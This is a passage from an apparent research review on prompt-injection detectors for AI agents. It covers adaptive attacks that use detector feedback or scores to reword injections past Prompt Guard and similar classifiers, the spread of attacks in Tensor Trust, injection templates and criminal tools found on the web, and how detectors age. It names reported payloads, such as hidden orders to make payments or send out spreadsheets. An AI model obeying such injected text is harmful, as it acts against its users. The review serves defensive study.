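Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the search without the scores, so we can't tell from their results how much the scores helped. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results without them. Its attack program was told only that the defence had blocked an injection, that the model had ignored it, or that the reason it failed was unclear. Success rates rose from 25–30% with fixed attacks to 92% against Prompt Guard, and from 22–27% to 79% against PIGuard. Hiding the scores would evidently not have protected either detector, although all these rates would probably have been lower with a stronger model, since the one attacked was small and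 followed injections 99% of the time without a defence.

DataSentinel did better in the same test, where 45% of attacks succeeded against it, and Attention Tracker let only 1% succeed. But Attention Tracker flagged so much harmless text that the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.15.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a success by any participant counted, while the search had only one run per scenario. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the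 search.

In the competition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard in place. A detector that only blocks text can't make injections more persuasive. More likely, participants applied what they had learned in the undefended version, or more skilled people attempted the defended one. The success rate therefore depends on the attackers' skill and what they have already learned, as well as on the defence.

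The researchers conclude that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform once attackers adapt to it. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of those found in searches of the public web.

### Learning or just trying again

A higher success rate after many attempts doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 14% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

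This matters for interpreting *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It pits language models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defending model's earlier responses. The defending model starts afresh each time. When only the first round counts, the attacks succeed 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds the rates are 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contest stopped. (The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

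Repetition alone might explain much of that increase, at least for Gemini, so Jain and colleagues ran another experiment on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none. The sample is small, but a difference this large would very rarely occur by chance. This result is the most direct evidence that feedback itself helps attackers, although the experiment tested a model's own resistance without a separate detector.

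Most of what the attackers learned was specific to the model they targeted. When the researchers replayed successful attack sequences, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other two.

Another competition gives less support to the idea that people improve steadily with practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If everyone had been getting better, the curves of successes against attempts should have bent upwards. Some did for a while, perhaps after someone found an effective approach and reused it. Participants could also switch to harder scenarios as they improved, which would hide some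 of the learning.

An attacker's ability matters too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Their attacker, a group of AI agents that see the results of every attempt, still succeeded against every model they tested, and succeeded more often when a more capable model ran the agents. The researchers switched off Google's protections around its Gemini models, so the results don't show how well a detector would have worked against these attacks.

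### Feedback, incentive and the speed of drift

These findings suggest a hypothesis about drift. Wording changes quickly when authors can tell that a filter stopped them and have enough to gain from getting through. It changes slowly when either condition is missing. An author benefits from rewording if

Δp × g > c

where Δp is how much the author expects a new version to raise the chance of success, g is what success is worth, and c is the cost of writing and placing the new version. Feedback makes Δp larger because the author knows what to fix. A higher payoff raises g. Language models lower c, so drift could speed up even if attackers learn no more than they do now.

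The hypothesis would reconcile the unchanging templates on public websites with the laboratory results. Most website owners get no feedback and have little to gain from rewording, whereas competitors got a response after every attempt and could win money. Chen and colleagues used a program to revise injections from real pages. It received even better feedback, including a list of the parts of its goal that the agent had not yet carried out, and its success rate was as high as 95%.

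The laboratory studies provide both feedback and motivation, while most of the web provides neither. Only the small memory experiment by Jain and colleagues separates the effects of the two. The platform evidence can't, because Instagram's restrictions both showed users which tags were moderated and gave them a reason to avoid those tags. Zhao's captions suggest that money alone isn't enough to drive evasion, since videos with advertisements had fewer altered words overall.

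Other explanations for the unchanging templates are at least as plausible. Many agents that read the web may have no detector. An old injection would then work as well as before, and even an author with perfect feedback would not change it. If this is the main reason, the wording should start to change after a widely used agent adds a detector, particularly on sites that the agent often visits.

Feedback may also make no difference when the stakes are low. Someone who adds a joke instruction to a profile page won't keep refining it, whatever a detector reports. If this is right, injections meant to steal money or data should change faster than pranks and attempts to deter scrapers, even when the people writing them get the same information.

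Or the wording may already be changing in ways that searches for known phrases miss. This is the most worrying possibility for anyone who uses those searches to keep a detector up to date.

The evidence best supports the feedback hypothesis as an account of what determined attackers could do. For the web as a whole, low stakes and undefended agents may be explanation enough. A competition could test the role of feedback directly by offering everyone the same prizes and randomly assigning participants to see nothing, the agent's action, a block message or a score after each attempt. Abdelnabi and colleagues have released the software behind their contest, so such a competition would not have to be built from scratch.

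### Whether to hide the verdict

If feedback helps attackers, operators have a reason to hide a detector's verdicts. Platforms that reduce a post's reach without notice already do something similar, and the TikTok interviews show how this harms users. People who don't know the rule avoid words they could have used, and they can't contest a decision they never hear about.

Operators of agents can avoid part of this problem. On a platform, the person who wrote the blocked text is also the user who deserves an explanation. In an indirect injection, the author is usually a stranger, so an operator can tell the user about the block without telling the author. The user needs to know because if an agent silently drops a supplier's email, its summary will be incomplete and nobody will report the mistake.

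Numerical scores are easier to withhold, because most users don't need them. The agent can say plainly that it left out part of a document and offer a safe way to inspect the omitted part. This gives users what they need and reveals less to attackers.

This protection is limited because an attacker can often open an account with the same service, send injections to it and read the messages meant for users. The agent's behaviour can also show that an injection succeeded.

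Hiding a detector's verdicts gives no protection if the attacker can download the detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this by using 91 injections against two detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and the second version of Protect AI's detector. A language model reworded the injections, and the attacker used the detectors' scores to choose which version of each to keep. About one in six injections yielded a version that the detector passed with near certainty and that still worked on the agent. That is far below the success rates in the larger adaptive studies, but this attacker had only a few versions of each injection to choose from and did all the testing in private.

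Operators can also keep secret which detector they use. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives some reason to do so. Text optimised against a probe on one model's activations cut the probe's recall from 100% to 48% at a 5% false positive rate. The same text barely affected a text classifier from Protect AI, whose recall fell from 62.5% to 60%. But those two detectors work in very different ways, and text that gets past one classifier may well get past another with similar training.

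Hiding how a defence works gives limited protection, and security researchers generally assume that attackers will find out anyway. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions across the two runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, their search-based attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of the design.

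Operators should withhold scores and detailed reasons from untrusted authors, since doing so has almost no downside, but they shouldn't rely on this to stop a persistent attacker. Withholding feedback mainly forces attackers to make more attempts, which helps most if someone notices them. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, giving the defending model a memory of earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. An email assistant loses that advantage if it treats the thirtieth suspicious message from one sender exactly like the first.

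Some safeguards don't depend on keeping attackers ignorant. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds against systems holding secret information. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code that examined each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was easier than an injection detector's, because the developer knew in advance exactly what had to stay secret.

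## How evaders share methods

Evaders can learn from each other as well as from what happens to their own posts. On platforms, they have two reasons to do so. They need their readers to understand a new word, and they can save one another work by comparing what gets past the filter. People who write prompt injections don't need to teach readers a word, but they can still save work by borrowing from other attackers.

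### Teaching readers a new word

A replacement for a moderated word is worth using only if enough readers know what it means. Suppose a filter stops a share b of the posts with the original word and a share m of the posts with the replacement. Everyone understands the original, but only a share a of the audience understands the replacement. The replacement then reaches more people when

a(1 − m) > 1 − b, or a > (1 − b) / (1 − m)

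If the filter stops 60% of posts with the original word and none with the replacement, the replacement gets the message to more readers once more than 40% of the audience understands it. The first authors to use it lose readers because too few people understand it yet, so each author would rather somebody else went first. Economists call this a coordination problem, because many authors would gain if they all switched but none would gain by switching alone.

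An author can explain the new word in public, which raises the share of the audience that understands it (a). But moderators can read the explanation too, and once they act on it, the filter catches a larger share of the posts that use the word (m). If the filter catches half of those posts, 80% of the audience has to understand the replacement before it is worth using. If it catches 60%, the replacement has no advantage even if everyone understands it.

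Evaders have less to teach their readers when they choose substitutes that readers can guess. Two TikTok examples from erynn young's *@lgosp3k* are "sects" for "sex" and "heaux" for "hoes". Readers can guess the original words from the sound, but moderators can guess them just as easily.

Even an obvious respelling may need explaining. Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025), in *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame when I have to …*, interviewed 15 sex education professionals who post on social media. When one of them wrote "seggs", viewers commented that she wanted to talk about sex but couldn't even spell it. She spent two to three months replying to every comment to explain the spelling, and any moderator could read those replies too. The viewers had understood the word but not the reason for respelling it, so early users of a convention can lose time and credibility even when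 its meaning is clear.

Hashtags make the conflict worse because people use them to find each other. A tag is useful only if everyone uses the same one, and a moderator who learns it can find all the posts with a single search. Salon (2021) reported that people spreading false claims about COVID-19 vaccines on Instagram were using new hashtags that the platform's moderation hadn't caught up with. A community can keep evading moderation this way only if it tells its members each new hashtag.

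Some tricks don't require the audience to learn anything. In 2021 Instagram introduced stickers that encouraged vaccination. *Why are anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram using the "Let's Get Vaccinated" stickers?* (Carter, 2022) reported that some opponents of vaccination put them on their own posts, saying it helped them avoid moderation. Whether or not they were right, followers could read the posts without knowing what the sticker was for, so only other influencers needed to hear about the trick. Similarly, attackers need to share most prompt injection tricks only with each other.

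### What creators tell each other

The most detailed account of how creators share such knowledge is Bishop's (2019) *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, a study of beauty vloggers. Bishop followed more than 30 British vloggers across several platforms between 2015 and 2018. She also interviewed ten vloggers and nine people from the surrounding industry, such as talent agents. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean theories and strategies about recommendation algorithms that people work out together and share to keep their videos visible and their income steady.

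Much of this gossip happened in message groups and closed Facebook groups. A group for small London channels asked applicants to prove they lived locally and posted regularly, and was more likely to admit people its members already knew. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, offered its members a "Platform Changelog" of changes that creators had noticed and YouTube hadn't confirmed. Membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and many of the vloggers told Bishop they couldn't afford it. Closed groups make it harder for a platform to learn what creators know, but they also shut out newcomers, who know the least.

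One vlogger described members of a group asking each other whether they were having a terrible week too. One creator would need to make about 17 videos with a suspect word and 17 without it to detect a halving of views. A group of 17 creators who compare results can get the same evidence in a day if each makes one video of each kind. But in practice, people who have had an ordinary week are less likely to speak up, which makes a bad week look like a change by the platform.

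Vloggers also collected evidence from their fans. When creators suspected YouTube of leaving some new videos out of subscribers' inboxes, the vlogger Rachel Levin asked her Twitter followers for pictures of their inboxes. She got 41 images, many of them irrelevant. Others posted their theories on open forums. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes*, an analysis of 144 posts on Reddit's r/NewTubers, found similar gossip there, where anyone, including YouTube's staff, could read it.

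The vloggers wanted YouTube to recommend their videos, and few were trying to evade a filter. Bishop's findings are therefore evidence of how people share theories about a hidden rule, not of how often the shared advice works. Bishop's later article, *Algorithmic experts* (2020), is about self-styled experts who build careers on selling theories of YouTube's algorithm to other creators. Their advice can sell without working, because creators would find the experts' theories as hard to test as their own.

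### What attackers still have to share

The success of new wording in a prompt injection depends on how likely the agent's model is to follow it, rather than on what share of readers know it or how many other people use it. An injection's author has no audience to teach, so defenders never get the public explanation that helps moderators learn a new coded term.

Attackers can still save each other effort by sharing techniques, such as ways to hide text on a page or pose as an authority. They can also share templates and software that writes the injections.

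People were openly sharing jailbreaks before they shared many injections. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, whereas an injection overrides the instructions of the model's user or developer. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) note in *Tensor Trust* that people shared jailbreaks informally on Twitter and on a site called Jailbreak Chat, and that researchers, including Xinyue Shen and colleagues in 2023, had compiled more careful collections. This history is only a rough guide to how people share injections, because a thief with a working injection has a much better reason to keep it secret. Someone who posts a jailbreak has often used it in their own chat window and loses little if others use it too.

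### How attacks spread in Tensor Trust

Tensor Trust is an online game about prompt injection, and its records show attackers copying one another. Each player had a simulated bank account and wrote instructions telling a language model to say "access granted" only in response to a secret code. Other players, who couldn't see those instructions, submitted text meant to make the model grant access anyway. They could read its reply, and if they succeeded they took some of the account's money. The injections were direct and the models date from 2023, so the success rates are of little use now, but the evidence of how players learned from each other is probably more useful.

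Players made 563,349 attacks, of which 294,680 were distinct, so 48% repeated a text that somebody had already submitted. Of the 118,377 defences, 19% were repeats. Some of this repetition did not come from players copying each other. One person could try the same text on many accounts, and the attacks also include secret codes that players had extracted and then entered.

The changes in strategy are better evidence. Toyer and colleagues used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they have in common, to sort 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies, a grouping they describe as very rough. They then followed the strategies over nine weeks. Most players began by asking for access or for the hidden instructions. Later they took up a role-play in which the model had to act as a talking door with a new code, and after that a rare token that disrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Strategies spread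 quickly because the game showed players the attacks on their own accounts, and players worked the best ones into their next attempts.

Two of the methods started outside the game. Martin Fell had included the rare token in a public list of tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat, and a Twitter post had shown the model going astray when asked to repeat one letter. Players adapted both findings to attack each other.

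The rare token is the closest thing attackers have to a shared vocabulary. People passed it to one another like a coded term, but it worked because of a flaw in how one model processed it, so nobody had to agree on what it meant. It was also easy to detect. Because the string is rare in ordinary text, a keyword list could catch it with a single entry and few false alarms.

Attacks don't always work on a new target, so an attacker who copies one still has to test it. The researchers adapted three of the players' attacks into jailbreaks meant to get three commercial chatbots to tell a joke they normally refused to tell. They had picked all three because the attacks looked promising, but only one worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two did no better than irrelevant text.

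### Shared templates on the web

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint reported ten prompt injections that it had found on live websites by searching for well-known phrases (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). They include a hidden order to pay $5,000 through PayPal and a command to delete files. Sewani concludes that templates shared across several domains suggest organised tooling more than isolated experiments.

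That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Sewani bases it mainly on one of the ten injections, which he thinks may be a widely distributed probe for finding susceptible AI systems, and he doesn't say how many sites had the same text. Searching for stock phrases is also bound to turn up injections that resemble each other. Site owners seem to have written several of the ten to amuse themselves or promote their own pages. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction for the reader's AI to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares Forcepoint's findings with Google's, reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

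Identical wording could come from a toolkit, but it could equally come from people copying a famous example from a blog post. People who copy an example independently are likely to hide it in different ways and put it in different parts of the page. Pages made with one tool should match more closely, down to incidental details such as the same markup, leftover placeholder or typing error. The number of sites that match in these details would be much better evidence of a toolkit than a shared phrase.

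Attackers seeking money sometimes borrow only the technique and write their own text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In the first, a page posing as documentation for a Python library told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. In the second, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. A detector trained on the wording of one page would learn little about the wording of the other. But both sets of attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their pages, and both hid their instructions from human visitors.

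Zscaler tested the pages on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two models mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

### Tools for sale

Several reports in August 2026, based on research that the security company Proofpoint published in July, said that criminals were selling injection tools. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, people on closed forums are developing, refining and advertising tools and services for indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, adds that subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The products generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample tells an agent to stop its task and send spreadsheets to an address the attacker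 controls.

Advertisements for these tools are weak evidence that the tools work. Proofpoint is unsure how consistently agents would follow the hidden instructions, and its researcher Yaniv Miron points out that most reporting on prompt injection so far has come from research and speculation, with little from observed attacks. Criminals also still rely heavily on deceiving people, because that works. Buyers of these tools may be paying for know-how they can't easily check, as customers of YouTube's algorithm experts do.

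Criminals also advertise for skills. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or work with specialists who can apply AI, including prompt engineers. Sophos also found that only a limited number of criminals had generative AI among their tools. Its findings cover criminal uses of AI in general, so the specialists sought may not work on prompt injection.

At least the people who build and advertise evasion tools have begun to coordinate through them, but nobody outside the forums knows how much the tools are used. Attackers are unlikely to develop a common vocabulary like the one on TikTok, because the model doesn't need one, so they would gain nothing from agreeing on it.

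### The price of a popular template

Sharing reduces the work each attacker has to do. If a hundred people use one template, the work of developing it averages out to a hundredth per person, but defenders also get a hundred chances to notice the same text.

Suppose each use has a probability q of leading a defender to recognise the template and pass it on to everyone who runs a detector. The chance that the template is still unknown after k uses is

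(1 − q)ᵏ

If a defender has a 2% chance (q) of reporting each use of the template, it has an 82% chance of surviving 10 uses and a 13% chance of surviving 100. On average, a defender first reports it on the 50th use. This average is the same whether one attacker makes all fifty attempts or fifty attackers make one each, but fifty attackers reach the 50th use much sooner. A customer who subscribes late may be paying for a template that has already been reported because other people used it.

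When a coded term becomes popular on a platform, moderators are more likely to notice it, but more readers also understand it. Popularity doesn't make an injection any clearer to the model. Its users share the work of developing it, but after that, each attempt only makes the others more likely to be detected. Serious attackers therefore have more reason than platform users to avoid common wording, and the wording that remains common will tend to come from people who don't care much about detection. That group probably includes most of the site owners behind the 54 dominant templates in Khodayari's web scan.

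The calculation assumes that defenders share what they find and that a detector given a template will catch every copy of it. A tool that rewords the template for each customer is meant to make the second assumption false.

### Variants on demand

Language models can produce such rewordings in large numbers. *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026) describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to generate, test and refine injections against an agent running on two Claude Sonnet models. Nasr, Geng and their colleagues had already used adaptive attacks to show that automated rewriting gets past several detectors when the software can learn from each attempt.

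A tool sold to many customers is in a weaker position than those attacks. Its makers may not know which detector a victim uses, and the victim's system may not return any result they can learn from. The tool's success then depends on whether a thousand variants from one generator share enough that a detector can recognise the rest after seeing a few. Measurements of this are hard to find.

Some of the weakness will probably remain. A generator can reword every sentence but keep the same request, the same way of hiding it and the same position in the document. An injection that steals money or files also has to include a destination for them. Those addresses will repeat unless the attacker keeps replacing them, which takes more effort than replacing words. Automatic rewording would do the most damage to pattern rules that look for particular phrases, and would probably do less to a detector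 that has learned to recognise the requests in injections.

To test whether a detector can learn to catch a tool's output from a few examples, researchers could generate 1,000 variants with one tool, train a detector on 10 of them, and measure its recall on the other 990 at a fixed false positive rate. They could then repeat the test with 50 and 200 training examples, and try the same detectors on variants from a second tool. If recall rose quickly, the tool's output would still behave much like a single template, and sharing the tool would make its users easier to detect, as sharing a text does now. If recall barely rose, defenders would gain little from collecting examples. The results on the second tool would show whether the detector had learned something about injections or only patterns specific to the first tool.

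### Sharing among defenders

Defenders face a problem similar to the one creators have with new words. Publishing an attack helps other defenders recognise it, but also shows attackers how to use it.

Competitions and games are one of the main ways researchers collect examples of prompt injection. Toyer and colleagues published nearly all the attacks and defences from the game Tensor Trust, with timestamps and anonymous player IDs, so others can reconstruct how each player's attempts developed. The data include failed attacks, which companies rarely see labelled as failures in their own traffic. Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest produced hundreds of thousands of attempts against known defences.

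How researchers select from such a collection affects what a detector can learn from it. For one of their benchmarks, Toyer and colleagues discarded every attack that players had used against only one account, on the assumption that it wouldn't work elsewhere. They then kept pairs of attacks and defences in which the attack fooled at least two of three models, which left 775 examples. This is a sensible way to find attacks that spread. A detector trained on these examples would learn to recognise the popular methods, but would be less prepared for text written for a single victim, such as Zscaler's false documentation page.

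Companies also publish what they find on the web. Forcepoint's report lists the addresses of the ten sites it covers, so others can block them immediately, but blocking those addresses doesn't stop the same text from being used on another site.

So far, few attackers on the open web seem to have adopted published methods. Google's scan found few of the advanced attacks published in 2025. But people who sell tools have more reason to read research than website owners do, and Fell's list of odd tokens shows how quickly a harmless finding can become a method once a motivated group notices it.

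Disclosing attacks before releasing them publicly can reduce the risk, as Toyer and colleagues did with their examples of attacks on real applications. Defenders could also exchange complete samples in closed groups and publish only descriptions of the methods. Developers of detectors would then get the repeated text they need without it becoming public. Such groups would have to decide whom to admit, and a small developer without connections could be left out, as many vloggers were when they couldn't pay the guild's fees.

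## How filters age and how defenders respond

When defenders share information about a new attack, they still have to update their detectors before it protects anyone. Until they do, their detectors rely on older examples, while attackers and ordinary users keep changing what they write.

A detector can lose accuracy without changing at all. Let sₖ(t) be the share of attacks that use wording k at time t, and rₖ the detector's recall on that wording. Its overall recall is

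R(t) = Σₖ sₖ(t) × rₖ

A fixed detector's recall on each wording, rₖ, stays the same, but its overall recall, R, falls as attackers move to wordings it catches less often. If it catches 98% of attacks in familiar wordings and 40% in a new one, R drops from 98% to about 81% once the new wording makes up 30% of attacks.

Harmless text changes too. A new tool may return records in a format that the detector has never processed, which can cause false alarms. Sometimes the correct label changes while the text stays the same. If a user starts letting an agent accept meeting invitations, an instruction that the detector should have flagged last week may be legitimate today. Collecting newer text doesn't fix outdated labels unless somebody also reviews them.

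### Newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) shows how fast an abuse filter can age. The study used 256,173 reader comments from 2018 to 2020 from a large German newspaper, whose moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them.

The researchers trained one classifier on the first year of comments and tested it on each of the next eight months. They trained a second classifier on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, excluding the ones used for testing. Both classifiers' F1 scores fell:

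| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The first classifier lost 0.18, but the second lost 0.12 even though its training data included comments from the test months. The later comments may have been harder to classify, or the mix of accepted and rejected comments may have changed. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.04 to 0.10. This 0.06 increase is better evidence of ageing than the first classifier's full 0.18 drop, though it may understate ageing because only a third of the second classifier's training data came from the test months.

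The classifiers' performance fell most sharply in March 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in comments from March and April. The classifiers relied on counts of frequent words and word pairs, so they couldn't use new words to classify a comment. The filter got worse because people had a new subject to argue about, which can happen without anyone trying to evade it.

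Ageing affects a filter's misses and false alarms differently. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared classifiers tested on texts newer than their training data with classifiers trained and tested on texts of mixed dates. On a dataset covering two years, testing on newer texts lowered F1 by 17.8 points for abusive texts and raised it by 1.8 for other texts. The classifier found fewer abusive texts, but those it flagged were more likely to be abusive. This kind of ageing is easy to overlook because users complain about false alarms but rarely know what a filter missed.

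### Ten months of jailbreaks

The closest comparable measurement for attacks on language models concerns jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

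Misses rose 27-fold, though the detector still caught most attacks. Two features of the data probably make the ageing look slow. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled, according to user votes, from only 76 distinct texts on a public website. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the changes in the jailbreaks reflect fashions among jailbreakers more than attempts to evade it.

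At a 0.1% false positive rate, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, whether the detector was given correct labels or used labels it had assigned itself. Self-labelling works if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to label them correctly.

The self-labelling detector worked less well when it started with less correctly labelled data. With only one week of such data, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% that an unchanged detector caught. It also failed on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers, and it can't learn from attacks that it has labelled harmless.

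### What testing on unfamiliar datasets measures

Most tests of injection detectors use undated data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested detectors on data from unfamiliar sources rather than from later dates. The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, including injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. An ordinary test trains the detector on a random part of each dataset and tests it on the rest. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the detector on every dataset except one and tests it on that one, and this is repeated for each dataset.

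For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets varied even more. On one unfamiliar dataset, a probe on one model caught 98.9% of the attacks and a probe on another caught none, so a good average is weak evidence of how a detector will do in a particular deployment.

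A likely reason is that detectors learn shortcuts. If every email in the training data is harmless, a detector can score well by treating anything formatted like an email as harmless. Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that ideally each correspond to one concept. If wⱼ is the weight that the detector gives feature j, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

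rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.05, so it was mostly useful for recognising that dataset. With a retention cutoff of 0.5, 28% of the top 50 features counted as shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares ranged from 14% to 56% when Fomin varied the cutoff.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features replaced them. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources didn't close the gap either.

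The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 doesn't show how fast a detector ages, because the left-out datasets differ from the training data in source, format and type of attack, and they aren't left out in chronological order. For example, a probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Enron collapsed in 2001, so the emails were more than 20 years old, and changes in wording after the probe was trained can't explain the higher rate.

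Researchers could measure how a detector ages by training it on data from before a certain date and testing it on later data. The dated injections in BrowseSafe++ would make this possible. Testing on unfamiliar datasets is more useful for predicting what happens when an operator connects an existing detector to a new kind of document.

### Missed attacks with near-zero scores

*Confidently Wrong*, from June 2026, suggests that operators won't find a detector's mistakes by looking through the texts with uncertain scores. It set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, then kept the threshold fixed while testing other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average score of the missed attacks was always within 0.01 of zero, and a score that low means the detector rated the text as almost certainly harmless.

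This result follows partly from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had to score below 0.028. The caught attacks didn't necessarily score high either. On one set of injections in emails and tables, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave attacks an average score of 0.003, including the 31% it caught. These scores are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, so "confident" may be too strong a word for the errors.

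Reviewing the least certain cases would still miss these attacks. Similarly, when Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it classified with the least confidence, its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%.

*Confidently Wrong* also separates two failures that need different repairs. The following results are for injections that changed the form of an assistant's output, such as its language:

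| Detector | AUC | Missed at the old threshold | False positives at the old threshold | Missed after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 0.42 | 69% | 39.7% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.63 | 69% | 14.5% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.59 | 97% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.91 | 81% | 0.1% | Not reported |

The three classifiers ranked these attacks either little better than chance or worse than chance, so they need different training data. The judge ranked them well, but its threshold was too high for this material. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, and the judge's false positive rate is low enough to allow it. Changing a threshold takes minutes, so it makes sense to check how well a detector ranks attacks before retraining it.

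### Detecting a change from scores alone

Correct labels arrive late or never, so some monitors look for changes in the scores themselves. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one such monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

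D = maxₓ | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds the level it normally reaches on harmless text.

In each of 800 simulated runs, the stream switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 prompts of a different kind. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream that had no switch. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the switch.

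These results are for an easy case, in which the monitor had to detect a stream of prompts changing from harmless to mostly harmful. Leong cautions that detecting this change is not the same as detecting a loss of accuracy. If one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, a window of 100 outputs contains none about 90% of the time, so the monitor can't detect the attacks from those windows.

Attacks that fool the classifier are even harder to detect. Leong streamed 22 attacks that one classifier had scored as safe, and the monitor on that classifier's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. A score monitor is weakest against these attacks, which matter most, because their scores look normal.

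Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also trigger the monitor. When that traffic included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although adjusting the monitor to representative traffic should reduce this. An agent that reads mail one day and spreadsheets the next would need a separate baseline for each.

A second detector can catch attacks that the first one misses. Llama Guard, which the attacker had not targeted, flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first classifier. In another experiment, an attacker who accounted for both classifiers got low scores from both on 11 of 20 prompts. Defenders can use disagreements between detectors to choose texts for review, but a persistent attacker can learn to avoid causing them.

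### The update cycle

Updating a detector involves five steps, and each takes time:

1. **Notice** that something got through. Reports from users, unusual actions by the agent and deliberate attacks by the defender's own staff can all reveal this.
2. **Label** the examples by checking what the text asked for and whether the user had authorised it.
3. **Retrain** the detector, or write a new rule or change the threshold.
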